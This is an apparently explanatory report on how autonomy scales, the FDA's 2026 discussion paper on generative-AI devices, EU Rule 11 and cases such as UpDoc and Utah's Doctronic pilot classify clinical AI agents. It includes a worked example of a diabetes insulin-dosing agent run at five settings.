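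All three scales rank the assistant as less autonomous than IDx-DR, but the profile shows that it is more automated at the first stage. IDx-DR analyses photographs that a member of staff chose to take, whereas the assistant selects what the doctor will read. If it leaves out a hospital admission, the summary still looks complete, and the doctor has only a few minutes to suspect that something is missing.

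### Counts of devices and trials

Two reviews have applied autonomy scales to products with FDA authorisation. In one of them, *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* (2021), Lyell and colleagues classed 23 of 49 devices as assistive, 12 as providing information autonomously and 14 as making decisions autonomously. The last group included software that moves suspected strokes up a radiologist's queue. This software orders the queue by itself, but a radiologist still makes the diagnosis, so it counts as autonomous only if its task is defined as ordering the queue.

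*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee et al., 2024) classifies 49 robots using levels much like Yang's. It places 86% at level 1 and 6% at level 3, with none higher.

The evidence on rater agreement is better for a device's function than for its level of autonomy. For *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, two researchers independently sorted 1,482 device listings by function, such as interpreting images or predicting risk, and agreed on 96.3% of them. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.94. Raters would probably agree less often about autonomy, because makers describe what their software produces more clearly than who will check it.

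Clinical trials give an idea of what may come next. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, sorted 8,532 registered trials into four levels. The highest level covers systems that can adjust treatment without a person reviewing each decision. Only 184 trials reached it, and 125 of those tested automatic control of blood sugar. Another 10 involved anaesthesia or sedation, including one that compares software controlling the dose of an anaesthetic during surgical abortions with experienced anaesthesiologists.

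A language model assigned the levels from the trial descriptions, and Rokach reports no check of those labels against human raters. The top level requires a system to adjust treatment, so a screener that clears patients without review would not qualify.

### Ability and permission

Critics object that many scales don't separate what a system can do from what it is allowed to do. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil (2026), uses a separate five-level scale for each. An assessor first rates the agent's capability, which sets an upper limit on its permitted level. The assessor then checks whether the risk at that limit is acceptable and, if it isn't, lowers the level until it is. If even the lowest level is too risky, the company has to redesign the application.

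This process depends heavily on whether people can undo the agent's actions. Zheng and colleagues would treat a coding agent's changes to stored source code as reversible, but not an agent's commands to a chemical plant. They report using the method to limit a capable data-engineering agent to a lower level of autonomy. They also warn that an agent that only gives advice can still do harm by making people's decisions worse.

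Ability and autonomy are harder to measure separately than to define. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation". Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If it does not reach a chosen success rate, they add the kind of help an approver would give, then a consultant's help, and so on. The least help the agent needs to reach that rate determines its level. But an agent can fail the first round because it lacks the ability or because its designers made it wait for approval, and the test gives it the same level in either case. To distinguish these cases, testers would need to record why each run failed.

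### What one number leaves out

A second objection is that a single level hides differences between stages, as the chart-reading assistant shows. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of clinical robots, recommends reporting four things instead: what the robot can sense and do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow runs without input, and who holds authority over it.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, doubt that stages solve the problem. They agree with an earlier critic, David Kaber, that models of stages and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The models' predictions often fail to match what happens in practice. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replies that adjusting the model can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

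Both sides can be right, because a profile can record how a hospital has divided the work even if it cannot predict how well people will do their share.

### Settings and certificates

Users can also change how autonomous a system is after someone has scored it. A level 4 agent lets its user choose which actions need approval, so a user who removes most of the approval requirements has something close to a level 5 agent. Mirsky gives the example of grammar checkers, which are at level 1 because they change nothing without the user's approval, although many now correct text automatically. Mirsky does not treat this as a problem.

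People may not know which role they have. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

Feng and colleagues suggest "autonomy certificates" as a partial solution. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent stays at or below that level. An outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit evaluator, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. Giving the agent a new tool or using it in a new setting would invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again, although a minor update could go through faster.

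A hospital could use such a certificate to refuse any agent above level 4. However, the certificate would constrain only the agent, not the people who use it. A doctor who started approving every request without reading it would not trigger a renewal, because neither the agent's specifications nor its surroundings would have changed.

A system's level of autonomy may also change over time. *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* (2026) proposes adjusting an agent's authority over the course of a patient's care instead of setting it once through a consent form. An agent might coordinate appointments during an illness and later only explain options. Each change would need to be recorded so that people could later tell which level applied when something went wrong.

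### Setting duties with a coarse scale

A rough shared scale is still useful for assigning duties, because that requires a threshold more than a precise measurement. The boundary between levels 2 and 3 in the vehicle standard determines whether the driver has to watch the road. The boundary between augmentative and autonomous in the AMA scale helps determine whether an insurer pays a doctor to interpret an image. Zheng and colleagues chose only five levels so that engineers, lawyers and risk staff could apply them in the same way.

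Thresholds can also slow an unjustified increase in autonomy. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) recommends that developers ask what evidence would justify the next level of action and what supervision the system still needs, rather than whether it is intelligent enough. Once levels are agreed, a hospital can require that evidence before it lets an agent send orders as well as draft them.

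A system's level should set only the minimum duties, and its profile can add to them, because makers can word their descriptions to stay just below a threshold, as in Europe. At level 1, the chart-reading assistant would need little beyond the doctor's approval of each order. But its profile shows that it alone selects what the doctor reads, so the hospital could also require it to link every statement to the original entry and list any records it could not open.

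## Supervised and autonomous agents in medicine: the FDA's 2026 proposal and the first cases

On 18 August 2026, the FDA put forward its own scale in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The scale grades each software function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The paper also includes 26 questions for the public, who had until 19 October to answer them under docket FDA-2026-N-7874.

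The paper is neither guidance nor draft guidance and changes no policy. Formal policy may take a while. Covington points out that the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, policy emerged from decisions on individual products. A draft could come sooner this time, because the FDA lists it among its priorities for fiscal 2027.

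The FDA is considering a new approach for a practical reason. An eye-screening program accepts only one kind of input and gives one of a few outputs, so a tester can check it on a representative set of photographs. A chatbot accepts any question and may answer the same one differently each time. For devices like this, the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

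### What the software does and how much harm it could do

The first axis of the FDA's framework is the activity of the software. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four positions:

1. The software gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke.
2. It gives information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
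3. It takes an action under a health professional's supervision.
4. It takes an action by itself.

Actions include prescribing a drug, starting a set of hospital orders and assigning a diagnosis. A version of IDx-DR built on generative AI might therefore count as taking action, although on Sheridan and Verplank's scale the existing product only suggests one option.

The second axis is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output, ranging from limited to severe. The examples in the table come from the discussion paper, as Crowell & Moring and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) report them.

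| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Using hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Action | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke |

The two actions differ in risk even if the software is equally independent in both. In the strep case, a test has already established the diagnosis and the standard treatment is well known, so the main danger is something like a missed allergy. A clot-dissolving drug can't be taken back once given, and it can cause fatal bleeding in the brain if the patient should not have had it.

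The grid is less helpful for comparing an action that could do little harm with advice that could do a lot. For example, it does not show whether software that prescribes for strep by itself is riskier than a chatbot that tells someone with chest pain to stay at home. Covington also notes that the FDA has not explained how much scrutiny each part of the grid would receive, or how the grid relates to device classes I to III.

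*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, which considers the probability and severity of harm. On this reading, more autonomous software is riskier because people have fewer chances to stop an error before it reaches a patient.

That makes the third position only as safe as the supervision. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its orders wrong at each of two hospitals. If doctors at the first hospital correct nine in ten of those errors, 0.2% of all orders reach patients with a mistake. If doctors at the second correct one in ten, 1.8% do, almost as many as with no supervision. The agent would have the same position on the grid at both hospitals.

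### Substance over wording

The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on action, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". For example, most patients would read "People with your symptoms and history usually need treatment within the hour" as advice to get treatment, although it contains no instruction.

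Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make such a message less directive either. This is stricter than the FDA's guidance on decision support, under which wording can affect whether software is a device, as in the chemotherapy example.

Conversations add another difficulty because they change as they go on. A patient might ask a chatbot what a normal blood pressure is, then mention a reading, then ask whether to take another tablet. The first answer is general information, but the third could direct an action. The FDA is therefore considering whether to assess the software over realistic conversations instead of one answer at a time. If it does, a maker could not rely on most of its chatbot's answers being harmless.

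The FDA also suggests that the same output may carry more risk for patients than for professionals, because patients are less able to tell when it is wrong, and it asks whether the risk differs between generalists and specialists. It is considering a higher position for software that measures something or processes a signal, since users often cannot check a measurement. Arnold & Porter report that the agency links this concern to the independent-review criterion for decision support. But the two frameworks do not match exactly, and the discussion paper does not change the existing policy on decision support.

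The proposal deals a little awkwardly with measurements that users cannot check. According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA places them higher on the consequences axis. But a user's ability to question a blood test result affects the chance that someone notices an error in time, not how much damage an unnoticed error does. A third axis for how easily the user can check the output would be clearer, though harder to draw.

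For software that decides whether a patient needs urgent care, the FDA counts both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals as errors. Missing an emergency can delay treatment. Unnecessary referrals cause anxiety and unneeded care, and patients may stop trusting the advice. A maker therefore could not make its product look safe by programming it to recommend an ambulance whenever it was unsure.

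### Assessing software as medicine assesses doctors

The FDA proposes a "competency-based" evaluation for generative AI, similar to the way medical schools test students on a sample of the cases they might meet and then supervise them in practice. The evaluation would apply to the finished product as the maker intends people to use it, rather than to the underlying language model. The amount of testing would depend on the product's place on the grid.

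The first stage, benchmarking, takes place outside clinical care. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which a maker would use those that suit its product:

- Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the product's purpose, and admitting uncertainty.
- Four concern clinical proficiency: medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as doses, and communication.
- Two concern generalisability: consistent answers when the wording changes, and performance across groups of patients.
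- One concerns agents, and covers planning and carrying out tasks with several steps.

The element for agents mainly requires an agent to keep its plans within safe limits, recognise when one of its tools has failed, and stop for a human check before doing anything irreversible. For example, an agent that prepares medication orders would fail if it queried the hospital's allergy database, got no reply, and concluded that the patient had no allergies. A fault like this is hard to find by grading only the final order, because most patients have no relevant allergy and the order would usually be correct.

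However, a human checkpoint shows only that the agent stops and asks for approval. The agent would pass this part of the test even if the doctor approved every request.

The graders would have to be independent of both the maker and the language model's developer. Those conditions would still apply "when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM", so the FDA seems open to one language model grading another. Innolitics, a consultancy that builds such grading systems, welcomes this. It suggests that experts could mark 1,000 of 10,000 reports to train a grader for the rest.

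The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take any of five forms. In rising order of rigour, they are:

1. a test on past inputs from real patients;
2. "shadow deployment", in which the software runs in a live clinic but nobody caring for patients sees its output;
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients;
4. review of real cases by clinicians;
5. a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

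The FDA does not expect every product to need a prospective study, but cheaper methods cannot measure everything. Shadow deployment shows how often the software is wrong, but not how often a doctor would have corrected its errors, because no doctor acts on the output. For supervised software, the correction rate matters as much as the error rate.

The agency recognises part of this problem when it discusses what to compare the software with. The comparison could be with a panel of qualified clinicians or a "median clinician in practice". Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes another option, in which testers measure a clinician and the device together as a "human-AI team", if that is how the maker intends the device to be used. This would be a fairer test of supervised software than scoring the software alone, but the result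 would still depend on whether the clinicians in the study were more careful than those who later used the product.

Lenz finds most of the proposal familiar. In her view, benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device makers already call verification and validation, and the new names may cause confusion. She sees a more basic problem in that the proposal does not advise makers on how to specify what a generative product is supposed to do. Without that specification, it is unclear what score should count as a pass.

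### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

In the proposal that could change most for makers, the FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors the device more closely once it is in use. The FDA describes three kinds of monitoring. The maker could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, independent clinicians could review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and the maker could watch for a decline in performance as patients, data or the software change.

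Such an arrangement would fill the gap in the special controls for IDx-DR, which require no measurement of accuracy in clinics after the sale.

Innolitics argues strongly for the trade. A study before sale tests one version of a product on one group of patients, and may be out of date within months. Monitoring continues for as long as people use the product, and it can find failures that nobody predicted. Studies before sale can also bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. (Innolitics has been proposing the arrangement to the FDA since 2024, and would gain work from it.)

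The argument is convincing for faults that appear only in use. For example, a language model's developer may update it without the device maker's involvement, and no study before sale can cover a model that does not exist yet. The argument is weaker for faults that an ordinary study would have found, because early patients are exposed to a risk that the maker could have discovered first. Monitoring then helps only if someone can act on the results quickly.

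Updates also complicate the plans that makers use to agree on changes with the FDA in advance. Hall Render points out that such a plan must describe the changes, but that changes to a generative system are often hard to specify beforehand. One answer would be to repeat the original benchmarks after each update and compare the scores.

To help device makers who build on someone else's model, the FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, such as where the training data came from and how the model tends to fail. A device maker could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but would still have to prove that its own product is safe. The agency concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

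"Drift" in these proposals means a decline in the software's performance, not autonomy drift, in which people stop checking the output. None of the three kinds of monitoring would necessarily detect autonomy drift. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of an agent's orders would learn how many were wrong, but to tell whether the supervising doctor was still checking them, they would also need a record of what the doctor did with each one.

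### UpDoc: a conversation around a fixed protocol

The FDA had already cleared a product that uses a language model when it granted 510(k) clearance (K253281) on 23 December 2025 to UpDoc, which helps people with diabetes manage their insulin. Innolitics summarises the design as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside". The language model talks to the patient, but a fixed set of rules reportedly sets the dose, and a clinician supervises.

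A patient using such a system might say that this morning's blood sugar was 180 and that they forgot last night's injection. The language model would extract the reading and the missed dose, the protocol would determine what to do, and the language model would explain the result. The same inputs would always lead to the same dose, so testers could check the protocol much as they would check a calculator.

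The conversation can still cause errors. If the model records 180 as 118, the protocol will calculate the wrong dose even if it works as designed. But a maker can reduce this risk by having the software repeat the number back to the patient, which is much easier than guarding against a language model that chooses doses itself.

UpDoc reached the market through the 510(k) route, even though adjusting long-acting insulin is one of the FDA's examples of advice that could do serious harm. Its fixed protocol probably made it much easier to show that it was substantially equivalent to an earlier product, as that route requires. Innolitics concludes that a narrow function under a clinician's supervision can already get through the existing system.

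MedTech Dive, however, reported after the discussion paper came out that no medical device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". The two accounts are compatible if UpDoc was not yet on sale, or if the phrase covers only devices in which generative AI itself performs the medical function, since in UpDoc the protocol performs that function.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has allowed software to go further. In January 2026, its Department of Commerce announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Utah relaxes some of its rules for the company during the pilot and oversees the results. The programme began with about 190 common drugs and excluded pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections.

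The pilot removes doctors' review one drug class at a time. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in a class before the prescriptions go out. After that, the software can renew drugs in that class without a doctor approving each one first, although it is meant to pass uncertain cases to a doctor. Each class therefore starts at the third position on the FDA's activity axis and moves to the fourth.

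This design is more cautious than switching off review for every drug at once, and it ties the change to evidence from the task. But 250 cases can rule out only fairly common errors. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence, or about 120 a year in a class with 10,000 annual renewals. The calculation assumes that the doctors would have noticed any dangerous renewal they saw.

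Before the pilot, Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That is encouraging evidence of the system's general medical knowledge, but renewing a prescription is a different task because it repeats a decision a doctor has already made. The main danger is that the patient's condition has changed since then, such as through pregnancy or failing kidneys, and that the patient does not mention it or the software's questions do not cover it.

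Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI system. Like the contracts that the maker of IDx-DR offers clinics, the insurance helps determine who pays for an error, but it does not show how often errors happen.

The pilot rests on state law, which governs who may practise medicine and prescribe. Utah can suspend its own rules, but it cannot exempt a product from federal device law. The FDA says it regulates devices, not generative AI as such, and that some agents may be outside its remit, such as those that only coordinate care or write notes. Hall Render gives "clinically significant action" as an example of what could bring an agent under FDA regulation. Renewing a prescription without a doctor's approval seems to fit that description.

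### What people told the FDA

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports the two axes but wants the FDA to use them only to guide how much evidence a maker needs, not as an unofficial new classification system. It also asks for objective criteria with worked examples. The Chamber agrees that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive, but complains that makers learn from this only what will not work.

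The Chamber's warning about boundaries is a good one. If a small change in how a product is described greatly changed its maker's obligations, companies would design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber wants requirements to rise gradually. It also dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks.

The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that tells a patient to change a medicine now. It argues that the risk depends on how an output leads to action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. This approach is sensible, but it makes the rating depend on a reviewer whom the maker does not control.

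Doctors' organisations and other providers were more concerned with responsibility. The AMA called for risk-based oversight, which is also the FDA's starting point. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be accountable for the safety and performance of their products, because they are best equipped to evaluate them.

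That is a reasonable division of labour for the product as a whole, since a family doctor cannot benchmark a language model. It is harder to reconcile with the third position on the activity axis, where the software counts as safer because a clinician supervises it. If clinicians cannot evaluate the product, the FDA needs to specify which errors it expects them to catch.

Patients and industry are likely to disagree about the proposal to reduce testing before sale and add new duties to make up for it. In an earlier consultation on monitoring all AI devices in use, patients called for stronger reporting after sale, medical groups said that manufacturers should do it, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules, MedTech Dive reports. A company might therefore welcome the reduced testing but oppose the new duties.

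### Whether the FDA has the power

The FDA says the discussion paper does not address whether its ideas fall within the agency's current legal authority. Lenz thinks the proposals for premarket testing fit existing processes, but that the FDA may need new powers for the monitoring ideas. She explains that under current quality rules, a maker must verify a released product again when the maker changes its design. But a generative product may perform differently even when its maker has changed nothing.

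Opinions were divided before the paper appeared. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, thought the agency's existing powers were sufficient both before and after a device is sold. The American College of Radiology said the FDA needed to update its pathways.

AdvaMed's position has some support in the statute, which lists post-market surveillance among the special controls the FDA can attach to a class II device. The agency could therefore probably require some monitoring when it authorises a new type of product through De Novo, just as it required training and labelling for IDx-DR. It would find it harder to impose the same duties on products already on sale, or on the developer of a language model that sells no medical device.

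A lack of legal power may not be the main obstacle to the trade. Lenz notes that existing FDA guidance allows data collected after a device goes on sale to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in her firm's experience the device centre has been reluctant to use that option.

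## Classifying an AI agent with these criteria: a worked case

A hypothetical agent at a diabetes clinic shows how the American, European and engineering criteria apply to the same product. The clinic treats adults with type 2 diabetes who inject long-acting insulin once a day. Once a week, the agent reads each patient's record, including laboratory results, weight, medicines and clinic notes, and works out whether the insulin dose should change. It runs on a language model, uses no images or sensor readings, and handles no emergencies. It shows the guideline and patient facts behind every output.

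The clinic can run the agent in any of five settings:

1. It lists options for the doctor, such as more insulin, a second drug or a visit to a dietitian.
2. It recommends one dose, for example an increase from 20 units to 22.
3. It prepares an order for 22 units, which has no effect until a doctor approves it.
4. It sends the order unless the doctor objects within two hours.
5. It changes the dose alone, by at most 2 units a week, and tells the patient.

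### How the five settings compare

A question mark in the table means that two careful reviewers could disagree about the cell.

| Setting | US test | EU Rule 11 | Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | FDA's 2026 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists options | Not a device: the doctor chooses | IIa: informs treatment | 3 | Gives information |
| 2. Recommends one dose | Device, perhaps with enforcement discretion (?) | IIa: drives treatment | 4 | Directs an action |
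| 3. Prepares an order | Device, perhaps with enforcement discretion (?) | IIa: the doctor still decides | 5 | Acts under supervision |
| 4. Sends unless stopped | Device: needs no review | IIb: can lead directly to treatment (?) | 6 | Acts under supervision, or alone (?) |
| 5. Changes the dose alone | Device: acts alone and instructs a patient | IIb or III (?) | 7 or 8 (?) | Acts alone |

All five settings are towards the severe end of the grid's other axis, because the FDA cites advice on adjusting long-acting insulin as an example of high potential harm.

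Only setting 1 has a good claim to be outside US device law. It resembles an example in the FDA guidance, a product that lists cholesterol-lowering drugs to suit a patient's test results. A doctor can check each option against the guideline without knowing how the model found it, so the agent could meet criterion 4 even if the model gives a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at its list.

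A single dose is a specific treatment output, which makes setting 2 a device. The FDA would not enforce device requirements if only one dose were clinically appropriate, but that is hard to argue for insulin, where one doctor might choose 22 units and another 24. The maker could avoid device classification by having the agent list 20, 22 and 24 units, which would turn setting 2 into setting 1 without making the agent any safer.

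The doctor's approval does not settle the status of setting 3, because the guidance treats software whose output a professional reviews in different ways. The FDA tolerates software that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, which a professional should revise and finalise. But it classifies software that creates a radiotherapy plan for a professional's review as a device, partly because the software analyses images and partly because the plan is a "specific treatment directive". A completed insulin order looks more like the radiotherapy plan.

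Settings 4 and 5 fairly clearly fall outside the exemption, which covers software that supports or provides recommendations, because sending an order goes beyond both. Two hours may be plenty of time to review a dose, but the maker designed the software in setting 4 to go ahead without a review. Giving the dose to a patient would be enough on its own for setting 5 to fail criterion 3.

In Europe, the agent is a medical device in every setting. The classes in the table depend on treating type 2 diabetes under a clinic's care as a serious condition but not a critical one, which puts settings 1 to 3 in class IIa. In setting 4, a patient can be treated without anyone deciding on the treatment, which suggests class IIb, though a maker could argue that the doctor still makes the decision. Setting 5 is harder to classify because Rule 22 puts a system that measures blood sugar and adjusts an insulin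 pump in class III, but this agent controls no pump, and the patient still gives the injection. A notified body that read Rule 11 literally could put all five settings in class III, because a large enough insulin overdose can kill.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale separates the settings best. Only setting 5 is hard to place on it, because the agent informs the patient at once but the doctor may learn of the change only by opening the record. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, setting 4 falls between level 4 (approver) and level 5 (observer), because no level covers consent by silence.

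Setting 4 is also the doubtful case on the FDA's grid, because a doctor who reads each order within two hours is supervising the agent, but one who is in meetings all afternoon is not. As Covington points out, the grid also has no test for which functions are devices, so Setting 1 has a position on the grid even though the agent is probably not a device in that setting.

### A cleared product close to setting 5

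UpDoc, the insulin software that the FDA cleared in December 2025, works much like setting 5. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the method for adjusting the dose. Patients then report their readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software tells them what dose to take. The summary describes no step in which the clinician approves each dose.

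UpDoc is in class II, and the summary lists no clinical study. The maker submitted software documentation and usability studies with patients and clinicians, and compared the product with an earlier insulin system called d-Nav. A product's legal category can be a poor guide to what it does. UpDoc has nothing to do with lungs, but the regulation that covers it is titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator".

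The summary mentions a conversation service called "UpDoc Agent" but does not mention a language model. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company calls its wider platform "agentic" and says clinicians can use it to deploy AI agents connected to patients' records. The clearance covers only the insulin software, so another agent on the same platform would need its own classification.

How the software arrives at the dose may affect the maker's work more than the choice between settings 4 and 5, but the table doesn't record it. If the clinic's agent applied a formula that the doctor had set, its maker could name UpDoc as a predicate. If the language model chose the dose, that comparison would be much harder, and the FDA would probably want clinical evidence.

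### Small changes that move the result

If the agent in setting 1 also starts reading data from patients' continuous glucose monitors, it becomes a device in the United States because those readings form a pattern, even though the doctor still chooses from the same list. Its position on the autonomy scale stays the same. In its device database, the FDA (2025) lists Dexcom Smart Basal, which it cleared that November, as a "Continuous Glucose Monitor Informed Insulin Dose Calculator".

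The agent might avoid this result if a doctor read the monitor's trace first and wrote "low most nights" in the notes. The FDA's guidance accepts software that uses a diagnosis from a heart monitor report, if the software does not analyse the trace itself. The guidance also accepts a program that uses a lung patient's average daily step count. It is less clear whether an average blood sugar figure from the monitor's own software would count as medical information or as part of a pattern.

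In Europe, new data can change which law applies. The EU has a separate regulation for in vitro diagnostic devices, such as laboratory tests on blood, with its own classes from A to D. According to the software guidance on the European Commission's website, that regulation covers software whose data all come from such tests. If the data are mixed, the maker has to weigh which source matters most to the product's purpose. The table keeps the diabetes agent under Rule 11 on the assumption that notes, weight and medicines matter enough, but a maker could dispute that. Adding a continuous monitor would strengthen the case for Rule 11, because it measures sugar inside the body.

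Sending the agent's list of options to the patient instead of the doctor would have a larger effect in the United States, where the agent would become a device under criterion 3. In Europe it is already a device, and its class would not automatically rise because Rule 11 does not mention who receives the information. A May 2025 draft of the revised EU guidance, available from the German industry association Pharma Deutschland, lists software that recommends insulin doses to patients using a pump, pen or syringe as an example of a device.

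The content of the message also matters. A reminder that a blood test is due is very different from a message giving a new dose, but a clinic could switch on "patient messages" without distinguishing between them.

Urgency can also change the result. If the agent listed options for a patient whose blood sugar was dangerously low, the doctor might have no time to check the basis for them, and the list would fail criterion 4. The maker could prevent this by having the agent refuse such cases and alert staff, but alerting staff to an emergency is also a device function.

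Makers can agree some changes with the regulator in advance. UpDoc's plan for future changes allows new languages, new sources of data and even dosing rules for meals, as long as the same inputs always produce the same dose. Such a condition would be hard to write for an agent whose language model chooses the dose.

### Where an agent strains the criteria

A real agent would have many outputs, although the table treats it as having one. In one week it might notice that a kidney test is out of date, order the test, wait for the result, change the insulin dose, write to the patient and book an appointment. Lassiter and Bent quote Anthropic's definition of agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". On that definition, the maker cannot list every sequence of steps before the product goes on sale.

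Both legal systems can divide a product into parts. The FDA looks at each function separately, and the EU guidance separates modules with a medical purpose from those without one, such as invoicing. Booking appointments is then administrative, a reminder about a test can be non-device decision support, and dosing is a device function. But the parts affect each other. If the agent opens the wrong patient's kidney result during an ordinary records search, it can then get the dose wrong. The maker therefore has to test the whole sequence, even if the law regulates only one step in it. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether multi-step action and the use of outside tools call for extra evaluation, as Arnold & Porter note.

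#### Approval of a plan

A doctor might approve the plan "bring this patient's morning blood sugar into range over the next month" and never see the individual orders. The clinic could describe this as setting 3 because a doctor approved the plan, but for each dose the agent would be in setting 5.

Small error rates add up over a plan. If an agent takes 12 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it will make at least one mistake in carrying out about 11% of its plans, assuming the mistakes are independent. A doctor who reads only the initial plan cannot catch these mistakes.

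Approving a plan can still be reasonable if the plan determines the steps. UpDoc's clinicians approve a maximum dose and a method for adjusting the dose, so they can work out in advance how the software will respond to any reading. A plan to "bring blood sugar into range" leaves the agent free to choose how.

Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints from escalation. A checkpoint is a pause that always happens at a fixed step, such as before any order goes out. With escalation, the agent decides when to stop and ask, for instance when the records contradict each other. Escalation saves the doctor time, but a mistake the agent has not detected will not trigger it. A regulator that accepts "supervised" action should ask which of these the maker means, because only a checkpoint guarantees a person the chance to review the action.

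#### Permissions that users can change

The agent's five settings could be options in a menu. A maker might then apply for authorisation based on setting 3 but ship software that lets any administrator select setting 4 or 5. The sensible rule is to classify the product by the most autonomous setting the maker offers, because a product's design is evidence of its intended use. A maker that wanted the lighter regulation of setting 1 would then have to leave out the other settings.

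This rule doesn't cover permissions the clinic grants on its own, such as letting the agent's account sign orders. It also doesn't cover cases where the clinic replaces the doctor with another program, which Safin and Balta call delegation.

A similar problem arises when one program requests a recommendation from another. Feng and colleagues give the example of a general chatbot that passes a person's medical question to a specialised medical agent. Criterion 3 requires recommendations to go to a health professional, but here they go to a chatbot, even if a doctor is typing the questions.

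#### Models with no medical purpose

Instead of buying a medical product, the clinic could connect a general office agent to its patient records and ask it about insulin. The agent's maker advertises it for email, calendars and documents, so it has no medical intended use. It could therefore give the same advice as a regulated product without being regulated itself.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter examined this gap in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025). They gave two general models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, the FDA's criteria for non-device decision support, then posed clinical scenarios about either preventive care or emergencies. The models' advice on prevention met the criteria, but in emergencies they readily gave the kind of specific, urgent advice that would make software a device.

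Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably. That would not close the legal gap, because the legal test is the maker's intent, and the maker of a general model can truthfully say it intends no medical use. The study is better evidence that instructions alone are a weak way to keep a general model within the exemption. Innolitics advises makers of medical products to restrict inputs and outputs as well, so that users cannot turn a cleared device into a general chatbot.

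### Agents that buy goods or change software

The same five settings apply to an agent that buys supplies. It could list suppliers, recommend one, prepare a purchase order, send the order unless a manager objects within two hours, or buy on its own up to a spending limit and report the purchase. An agent that maintains software could do the same with changes to a program. Medical device law covers neither agent, but most of the questions in the medical tests still make sense for both.

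| Criterion | Diabetes agent | Purchasing or software agent | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to review | Time before the order goes out | Time before payment or release | Yes |
| Reviewable basis | Guideline and patient facts | Competing quotes, or the changed code and its test results | Yes |
| Severity | Dangerously low blood sugar | Lost money, or a failed system | Yes, with a different measure |
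| Reversibility | Nobody can take back an injection | A buyer can cancel some orders; deleted data may be gone | Yes |
| Who receives the output | Doctor or patient | Manager, engineer, supplier or customer | Yes |
| Type of input | Laboratory result or sensor trace | No real equivalent | No |
| Professional licence | Doctor or nurse | Usually none | No |

The time-to-review criterion needs one adjustment for purchasing and software agents, because they may produce far more items than a clinic does. Two hours is generous for reviewing one order, but it leaves only two minutes per order if 60 arrive together, and 24 seconds if 300 do. A rule for such agents should set the review time per item or limit how many items can wait at once.

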